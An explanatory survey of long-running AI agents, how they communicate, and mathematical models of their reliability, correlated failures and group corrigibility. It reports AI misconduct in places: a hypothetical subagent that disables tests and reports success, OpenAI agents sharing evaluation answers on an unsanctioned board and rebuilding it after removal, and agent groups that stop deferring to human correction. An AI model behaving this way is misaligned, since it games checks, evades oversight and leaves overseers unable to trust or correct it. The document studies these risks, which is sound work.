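# Long-running AI agents and how they communicate with one another

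## What long-running agents are and how they exchange messages

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools to reach a goal, with little or no human input between steps. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a command line, web browser, file editor or mail account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a request and stops, an agent keeps acting, and each action depends on the result of the previous one. A long-running agent works on one task, or in one role, for hours, days or longer. Coding is the most common work for agents that act with much freedom, because a program can check the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, reports that companies also use agents for research, scheduling and customer queries.

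### One agent at work

A developer might ask a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to find out why a login test fails and fix it. The software around the model, known as the harness, first combines general instructions, a description of each tool and the developer's request into one long text. This text is the model's context, and it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time.

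From that text the model produces more text, ending in a tool call, in a fixed format, to run the tests. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness recognises the call, checks it against any rules that apply, runs the command and adds the output, perhaps forty lines of error report, to the end of the context. Then it calls the model again with the whole text. This time the model makes a tool call to open the file that the error report points to. The next tool call edits the file, and the one after that runs the tests again. Once the model produces an answer without a tool call, the harness shows it to the developer and the loop ends.

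Reid and colleagues call this cycle "plan, act, observe", and they do not count a system without it as an agent. In symbols, if $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, the model $\pi$ produces an action, the environment returns an observation, and the harness appends both:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t + o_t$$

An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations. The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, so at step 200 the agent can draw only on what the model learned in training, the text in $c_{200}$, and whatever it can look up with a tool.

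### What a run of days needs

Now suppose the developer wants the company's whole web service moved from Python to Rust. The trajectory will outgrow any context window long before the work is finished, so the plain loop will stop working.

The usual remedy is compaction. When the context nears its limit, the harness has a model summarize the history so far, replaces the older text with the summary and continues. Summaries lose details, so if the developer wrote on the first day that nobody may touch the billing tables, the agent will still have that rule on the third day only if every summary has included it or the harness keeps the original instructions outside the part it compacts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of its internal use of a model built for very long tasks, reported that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions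 on long runs and that training on this ability helped. It did not attribute the problem specifically to compaction. Such forgetting is one possible cause of goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal that the agent was given.

The second addition is persistent memory, meaning notes or files that the agent writes and reads later, even after its context has been cleared. In the migration, these might be a list of finished modules, a record of decisions and a warning about a test that fails at random. The agent writes them with the same tools it uses for code. A wrong note looks the same as a correct one, and an agent that has lost the history behind a note can check it only by redoing part of the work.

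Memory also makes it possible to restart after a machine crashes or a session hits its time limit. The harness starts the model again with the original request, the notes and the half-migrated code. Whether this is still "the same agent" is partly a matter of convention. Reid and colleagues treat each running instance as a separate agent with its own context, even when many instances share one specification.

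Harnesses also set budgets in text processed, money, elapsed time or number of steps, and an agent that reaches its budget stops whether or not the work is done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on how its own staff use coding agents, reports that the median researcher's usage in October 2026 came to $2,400 a day at list prices, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000.

The harness determines when people can intervene. In the simplest arrangement, it checks each action, blocking forbidden ones and holding sensitive ones until the user approves. Over several days this gets tiresome, since the user must either answer a stream of requests or grant blanket permission. OpenAI argues that this approach can also miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, so it added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory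 and can pause the session. The user can then inspect what the agent has done and decide whether to let it continue.

The whole that acts is best called a hybrid system. It combines a language model with ordinary software, memory, tools and the people who direct it or approve its actions. (In control engineering, the term means a system with both continuous and discrete dynamics.) Distinguishing the model from the whole system helps explain both success and failure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, suggests that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models. If the migrating agent deletes the billing tables, the fault may lie in the model, in a summary that dropped the rule, or in a harness that gave the agent permission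 to delete them.

### How long a task an agent can manage

The standard measure of long-running agents' ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the tasks without reliable timings it uses estimates. An agent then gets six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time a task takes, the curve has the form

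$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses one half.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, and METR says it does not measure how long the agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would, so even a very difficult task may not take them long. An agent can also run for a week on a queue of ten-minute jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

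The values have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Marcus puts at 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on the model's ability, and it was running out of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR publicly stressed that the label "extremely noisy" was meant seriously.

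A 50% success rate is also a modest standard. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls to 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Under the formula, the two rounded horizons imply that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The same curve would give a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95% success, but that is an extrapolation. METR publishes no horizons above 80% because higher rates would need many more and much shorter tasks. The 50% rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks about as long as its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

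Two reanalyses from late 2026 suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

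*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's newest measurements, dated 20 November 2026. The values above all come from the older set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

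Data from real work suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI estimates that on its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and that on tasks of four to eight hours their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they would take a newcomer to the code, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Dividing Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which is fairly close to the 16 minutes at OpenAI. But that is the most generous correction available, and OpenAI's staff were probably using stronger models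 by October. The safest reading is that METR's horizons describe clean, self-contained tasks, and that an agent in a real company should be expected to fail at shorter ones.

### How agents communicate

One agent could work through the migration's modules in turn, but twenty agents would be quicker, and they would need to communicate. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents broadly, as any channel through which one agent affects another, so a file that two agents both edit counts as a link, just as a message does.

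In the simplest form, an agent called the orchestrator assigns work to other agents, called subagents, which report back. The orchestrator calls a subagent as it would any other tool. It writes a request ("convert the invoice module, keep the interface unchanged"), the harness starts a second model with a fresh context containing that request, and the subagent's report later comes back as the result of the tool call. The orchestrator normally receives only the report, not the subagent's trajectory. If a subagent disables two tests and then reports that all tests pass, the orchestrator has no other evidence about the tests unless it runs them itself.

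Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between several agents was still rare in the companies they consulted in mid-2026, with coding the main exception. They consulted only a small selection of firms, and the field is changing quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals.

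Peer agents, which have no fixed chain of command, often communicate through a chat or a forum. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched for security flaws in open-source software, each on its own virtual machine, and coordinated through a shared forum. Either an agent calls a tool to fetch new posts, or the harness inserts them into its context between steps. One post can enter dozens of contexts within minutes. Agents can also use a forum that their developers didn't supply, as some 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026 when they exchanged messages on a board that nobody had sanctioned.

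Agents can communicate through shared files and code repositories without messaging each other directly. One agent changes a function, leaves a comment or renames a folder, and the next agent to open the repository acts on what it finds. Reid and colleagues note that agents belonging to different people in one organisation already interact this way, through shared documents, calendars and code. This form of communication is probably the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear in message logs.

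Common protocols let agents and tools from different makers connect. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. A server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. The harness fetches the list and places the descriptions in the model's context. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" stating what it can do and where to reach it, and other agents send it tasks and get back progress reports and results. Neither side has to reveal its inner workings. The two protocols overlap in practice, because a "tool" offered through the Model Context Protocol may itself be an agent. Both specify how a message travels and can help establish who sent it, but neither checks whether the message is true.

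### What a message is to the agent that receives it

However it is sent, a message arrives as text in the receiver's context, alongside the user's request, the agent's own notes and the output of its commands. Nothing built into the text marks it as an instruction, a report or a lie. Harnesses do label where a passage came from, such as the user or a tool, and developers train models to give these sources different weight. But the label identifies only the source, not what kind of content it is or whether it is true, and a model can fail to apply the weighting it learned, whereas the operating system enforces file permissions. For example, if a subagent's report ends with "the user has agreed to drop the old database", the orchestrator receives the same words whether the claim is true, the subagent misunderstood, or the subagent copied the sentence from a web page written to deceive it.

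People have the same trouble with letters from strangers, but they usually know something about the sender. Anthropic argues that agents have had little exposure to exploitative senders and have few defences against them, since most applications test agents on carrying out users' requests. The difficulty grows as a company has less control over the other agent. A company can inspect every agent on an internal link, and it can bind a partner's agent by contract. Reid and colleagues point out that a link to an agent on the open internet may have no governance at all.

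An agent that runs for days among other agents therefore differs in two ways from one that answers a single request. It acts for longer, so it has more steps at which to make a mistake, more summaries that might omit a rule, and longer stretches without human oversight. It can also be influenced by more parties, most of whom its user did not choose. These differences compound each other, because an agent with persistent memory can write a stranger's claim into its notes on Monday and act on it on Thursday, when the original message is no longer in its context. Testing each agent separately will not establish whether the group is safe. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a collection of safe agents can be unsafe even when a single organisation controls them all.

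## What mathematical models predict about long runs and about groups

Mathematical models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether real agents meet those assumptions. In this field, only the models of success on longer tasks have been tested against much data. The others are useful mainly for identifying what researchers would need to measure.

### Success over many steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent has to get the first step right, and the second, and so on, so its chance of completing the task is

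$$P(\text{success}) = p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. A short test of single steps would hardly distinguish these two agents. If $p$ is the chance of getting each step right, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. This falls to one half at about 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second, so dividing the error rate by ten makes the manageable task about ten times as long.

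The assumption that one mistake ruins the whole run is usually too pessimistic. A coding agent that breaks something often sees a test fail and fixes it. If it repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, so an agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none. Mistakes may also not be independent, since a wrong note written at step 40 may cause more mistakes at steps 50, 60 and 70. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic if the agent mostly repairs its errors, or too optimistic if it mostly builds on them.

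### The half-life model and its test

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a continuous version of this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He replaced steps with minutes of skilled-human working time and assumed a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is always the same. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope:

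$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $h$ is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do a one-day task doesn't mean it can do a two-day task.

The model has only one free parameter, so it makes a sharp prediction about any other success rate:

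$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across all the models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, so the ratios ran from about 0.17 to 0.25, all below the predicted third.

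Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the constant-hazard prediction. METR's statement, as reposted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on the original suite of tasks, about 0.09 of the 50% horizon. A constant hazard with a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 50% figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but if the 27 minutes is right, even the lower end gives a ratio of 0.25, which is still below the prediction. According to a reader's comment on the post, the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen. A curve that only falls with task length cannot reproduce that pattern. According to the same comments, most of the two-to-four-hour tasks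 were in cybersecurity, so the type of task may have mattered more than its length.

Ord had anticipated this kind of explanation in a footnote. Every task could have a constant hazard, but some could be harder per minute than others. If half the tasks had a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half 20 hours, the average success rate would drop to 80% at about 21 minutes, as the agent started failing the hard tasks. It would reach 50% only at just under two hours, because the agent would still complete most of the easy ones. The ratio of the two times would be 0.18, even though every task followed Ord's model. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs suggests that tasks do differ this much or more. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a given task had the same result, compared with roughly 60% if the attempts had been independent given the task's length and the model's ability.

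Another possible explanation is that agents fail less as they go on, because they correct errors or because the dangerous part of a task comes early. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival that lets the hazard change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{k}}$$

If $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, and if $k < 1$ it falls. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). But the Weibull curve doesn't fully account for Claude Opus 4.5 either. Its ratio of 0.09 requires a $k$ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's fit gave it a value similar to other agents', which left Ord "pretty puzzled".

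Ord's first position may have been abandoned too quickly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the hazard changes during a task. If the 80% horizon of METR's logistic curve is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, exactly the same curve can be produced by hazards that stay constant during each task but differ between tasks, by hazards that fall during each task, or by hazards that rise.

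Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard changes as an agent goes on. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, two successes at one hour should be as hard as one success at a task longer than two hours. If it rises, the equivalent single task should be shorter than two hours. When Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five of the strongest models in the older data release, the test suggested a rising one, as one would expect if mistakes compound. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length and that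 a long task behaves like a short one continued. The paper is a new preprint by a single author, so for now it is better evidence against Hamilton's conclusion than for a rising hazard.

Part of the gap may come from METR's method. Because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, anything that flattens the curve, such as a few failures on very easy tasks, moves them further apart. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improves its results. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR also found that until March 2026 its software had applied a penalty that made every curve too shallow, and Claude Opus 4.5's original figures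 predate the correction. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its ratio would rise from 0.09 to about 0.29, nearly what Ord predicted.

The gap therefore rules out very little. The ratios fall below 0.32 for so many models that a constant hazard with equally hard tasks looks wrong, but the hazard could still be constant within each task. The ratio also hasn't kept shrinking, since the rounded horizons for Claude Mythos Preview, 4 hours and 16 hours, bring it back to 0.25.

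This uncertainty matters in practice because most useful work requires more than 50% reliability. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) separated the 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty from the 80% horizon for a task picked at random, where very hard tasks lower the average success rate. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, he estimated about 110 minutes for the typical task and 5 minutes for the random one. METR's own newer figure was 42 minutes. METR researchers replied that their method already comes close to the random-task version, and a statistician who works with them had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's.

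The models disagree far more at 99% reliability. Starting from a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's original model gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. A logistic curve fitted through Opus 4.5's two published horizons gives 7 seconds. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The curves diverge only where METR has little data, and Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. A company that needs 99% reliability from an agent will have to measure it on its own work.

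### Rare harmful acts

The same arithmetic applies to acts that are harmful rather than merely wrong, such as deleting a database or using somebody else's password. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000 per action, and a run contains 1,000 actions, then the chance that a run contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. Among 1,200 such runs, one should expect about 12 with a harmful act. These rates are invented for the illustration, since nobody has published a general rate of harmful acts per action. Still, they show why brief testing gives little reassurance. A developer who watched one complete run would see nothing wrong 99 times out of 100, and to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful act would need to watch about 300.

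The expected 12 does not depend on whether the runs are independent. Averages add up regardless of correlation, provided that each run's own chance stays at 1%. What correlation changes is how the harm is distributed. Twelve hundred agents might all meet the same trigger, or batches of twenty might share a faulty prompt:

| How the 1,200 runs are related | Average number with a harmful act | Chance that there are none | What happens otherwise |
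|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | about 1 in 160,000 | usually 6 to 19 runs |
| 60 batches of 20, each batch behaving as one | 12 | 55% | 20 runs at once, sometimes 40 or more |
| All behaving as one | 12 | 99% | all 1,200 at once |

An operator whose agents fail independently would learn about the problem quickly and could plan for a steady trickle of incidents. If the failures were fully correlated, the operator would probably see none until all the agents failed at once. Will Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that correlated failure is a realistic worry because many agents work in the same places, such as one company's code repository. If something in the repository makes a model misbehave, it may affect every copy of the model that reads it. He recommends that monitors run on different models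 from the agents they watch, ideally from a different model family.

The table does not account for two kinds of dependence between harmful acts. First, acts can cluster within a run because an agent that has broken one rule goes on to break more. The expected number of acts then stays at 12, but fewer runs contain them. Second, one agent's act can make other agents more likely to do the same. Each run's chance of a harmful act is then no longer fixed at 1%, and the expected number rises.

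### Why voting helps less than it seems to

A common precaution is to have several agents answer the same question and take the majority's answer. With five agents that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three are. If their errors are independent, the probability is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

If the five agents' errors are fully correlated, they are all right or all wrong together. The vote is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent, so running the other four adds cost without improving accuracy.

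Voting can even make a group less accurate than a single agent. Suppose the agents all answer the same 70% of questions correctly, but the other 30% contain some trap, and each agent is right on those only a third of the time. Each agent is then right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote among five agents is right on only 21% of the trap questions, which makes its overall accuracy 76%. Adding more voters pushes that down towards 70%, because voting amplifies whatever the agents tend to believe, including their shared mistakes.

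Errors made by copies of one model are probably closer to correlated than to independent. METR's repeated runs were often unanimous, which supports this, though two failed attempts at a programming task need not contain the same error. The calculation assumes questions with two possible answers. When there are many possible wrong answers, agents that fail in different ways will split their votes, and the correct answer may still get the most votes even if only a minority of agents choose it.

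### Behaviour that passes between agents

Epidemiologists describe an infection by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody else has the infection yet. The same idea gives a rough picture of a behaviour, such as a trick for cheating on a test, that agents pick up from one another's messages:

$$R = c \times a \times d$$

where $c$ is the number of contacts per hour, $a$ is the chance that a contact leads the other agent to adopt the behaviour, and $d$ is the number of hours an agent stays active after adopting it. With ten contacts an hour and a 2% chance of adoption, a 2-hour run gives

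$$R = 10 \times 0.02 \times 2 = 0.4$$

and a 24-hour run gives $R = 4.8$. These numbers are an illustration and come from no measurement.

The behaviour can keep spreading only if each case produces more than one new case on average. At an average of 0.4, it dies out after reaching about 1.7 agents on average, including the first. At 4.8, it dies out only about 1% of the time, when the first few agents happen to persuade nobody. Otherwise, the number of new cases grows nearly fivefold each round until the group runs out of agents that haven't adopted the behaviour. With these rates, the average reaches 1 in a run of 5 hours. Under this model, a group of agents could pass every 2-hour test and still fail when run for a day, even though the agents are no easier to persuade.

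The formula assumes that agents mix freely, that the group is large, that each contact has the same independent chance of success, and that an agent that adopts the behaviour keeps it and passes it on until its run ends. Real groups violate all of these assumptions. On a shared forum, one post can reach dozens of readers at once, but an agent that has ignored a suggestion nine times may be no more likely to accept it on the tenth. Compaction might delete the behaviour from an agent's context, while persistent memory might carry it into the next run and make $d$ much longer than 24 hours.

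Agents also differ in how receptive they are. Anderson points out that in the July 2026 OpenAI case, agents were unlikely to find the unsanctioned message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been especially easy to persuade. If only a tenth of a group is receptive to a behaviour, an average adoption chance of 2% means 20% for the receptive agents and zero for the rest. The behaviour then stops spreading once it has reached all the receptive agents.

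It is also hard to distinguish behavior that spreads between agents from behavior that has a shared cause. If 500 agents do the same forbidden thing within an hour, they may have learned it from each other, or they may all be copies of one model that met the same obstacle. A reproduction number applies only to the first case. Telling the two apart requires either comparing the agents with similar ones that could not communicate, or having a record of what each agent read before it acted.

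### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, modify it and switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found that a group of corrigible agents need not itself be corrigible.

They started from an older model with a single agent, the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Acting has a value $u$ to both the human and the agent, but only the human knows $u$. Switching off has value 0. Suppose the agent thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because a perfectly rational human approves the action when it is worth +10 and switches the agent off when it is worth −6. The agent waits because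 the human knows something that it doesn't. The agent is called corrigible if waiting is worth at least as much to it as acting at once or switching itself off.

A human who makes mistakes weakens this reason to wait. In the version with error, the human approves with probability $e^{u/b}/(e^{u/b}+1)$, where a larger $b$ means a more erratic human. If the agent's belief about $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then it is corrigible exactly when

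$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2b}$$

An uncertain agent defers, and an agent that is confident enough, relative to how much it trusts the human's judgement, does not.

Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the other agents have switched off. They define corrigibility for a group using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent likes waiting at least as much as its other options.

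In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. Each cell gives the first system's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

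When the second system is off, the first gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so it is corrigible on its own. By symmetry, so is the second. When both systems are on, it is an equilibrium for both to wait, and this is the best outcome. But it is also an equilibrium for both to act, because a system that waits while its rival acts gets 2 instead of 3. The group therefore counts as incorrigible, although the table doesn't imply that both systems will act. A system that expects its rival either to act or to wait does better by acting only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to act.

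The example is only an illustration, because the two nations compete. In the formal model, the two agents and the human all receive the same payoff, and the problem comes from how the agents' actions combine. If the value of both agents acting equals the sum of the values of each acting alone, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. Part of the reason is that, if the other agent acts, it contributes the same value whatever the first agent does, so the first agent faces the same choice it would face alone.

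The guarantee can fail when the actions interact. Take $\sigma = 2$ and $b = 1$, so that an agent defers when it expects a mean of at most 2. Two agents that each expect a mean of 1 from their own action are individually corrigible. Suppose, though, that the two actions together are worth 2 more than the sum of their separate values. If one agent acts, the other expects its own action to add 3, which is above the threshold, so it acts instead of deferring. This is true for each agent, so both acting is an equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" and report group incorrigibility for several other ways of combining actions.

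The result depends on the human making errors. In the formal model, a perfectly rational human always picks the best available outcome, so waiting can never be worse than acting, however the actions combine. The model also assumes that the agents maximise expected value, choose simultaneously and only once, and know each other's beliefs. Language models may do none of these things. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, which examines the framework behind the off-switch game, shows that even a single agent can stop deferring after small changes to three assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational, and that asking the human costs nothing. An agent that runs for days and has to wait for approvals violates at least the first and third assumptions. The theorem is best read as a counterexample showing that testing agents one at a time cannot prove that the group will accept correction.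 It does not estimate how often groups will refuse.

### Whether rogue groups tend towards ambitious goals

Anderson makes the more speculative claim that groups of agents acting against their developers' wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He credits the core of the argument, which is about selection and uses no equations, to a post by Hu and Mallen. An agent can often reach a modest goal alone, but it needs more computing power, permissions and help to reach an ambitious one, so it has more reason to recruit others. Ambitious agents should therefore start a disproportionate share of groups.

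Even if ambitious agents are more likely to start groups, the effect may be small. Suppose 1 in 1,000 misbehaving agents has an ambitious goal and is ten times as likely as the rest to start a group. About 1% of groups would then have an ambitious founder, which is ten times the share among individual agents, but the other 99% would still have modest goals. Nobody has measured how rare ambitious agents are or how much more often they start groups. Agents with modest goals can also get stuck. In the OpenAI case, agents seem to have sought out others mainly after getting stuck, which fits the recruiting mechanism, but they only wanted the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson replies that as agents become more capable, they will stop getting stuck on modest goals. That seems plausible if their tasks stay equally hard, but people usually give more capable agents harder tasks.

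If agents within a group occasionally pick up new goals, those with the most ambitious goals will try hardest to spread them, so the group's aims should become more ambitious over time. Ambition increases the number of contacts in the reproduction number, but it might also reduce the chance of adoption, since an agent that would accept a tip about a test may reject a more ambitious goal. The product of the two could therefore rise or fall. Anderson acknowledges that this part of the argument is more speculative and that the OpenAI group kept to its narrow goal throughout.

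Finally, monitoring and chance events break up some groups, and the more persistent ones should survive. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. This supports persistence better than ambition, because a group can be very persistent about something trivial. Anderson calls the evidence from the incident mixed. His argument is a reason to watch the goals of rogue groups as well as their size, but it doesn't yet justify a forecast.

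## Experiments on single agents over long runs

METR's time horizons compare short tasks with long ones, but long tasks also tend to be harder. To isolate the effect of length, researchers take a simple task, extend the run and see what changes. They can also rewrite the agent's history halfway through and check whether its next action changes.

An agent can depart from its task for quite different reasons, though people often call all such departures "drift". Suppose a developer forbids an agent to edit the billing tables, and on the third day the agent edits them. It may have forgotten the rule, because a summary left it out or because the model no longer uses a sentence so far back in its context. It may be imitating its own earlier actions, having edited one billing table by accident on the second day. It may have reinterpreted the goal and concluded that "move the whole service" includes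 the tables. Or the edit may be random, and a second run from the same point would have left the tables alone. Reminding the agent of the rule should fix forgetting, but it may not help with the other three causes.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a very simple long task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong.

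The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though every turn required the same kind of sum. In terms of the half-life model, this is a rising hazard.

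Accuracy might have declined because the context became too long or because the models were affected by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. They compared accuracy at turn 100, so every history was the same length. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, and that decline is due to length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which length cannot explain. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

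This is the clearest evidence that models imitate their own earlier output. They probably do so because developers first train them to predict how a text continues, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

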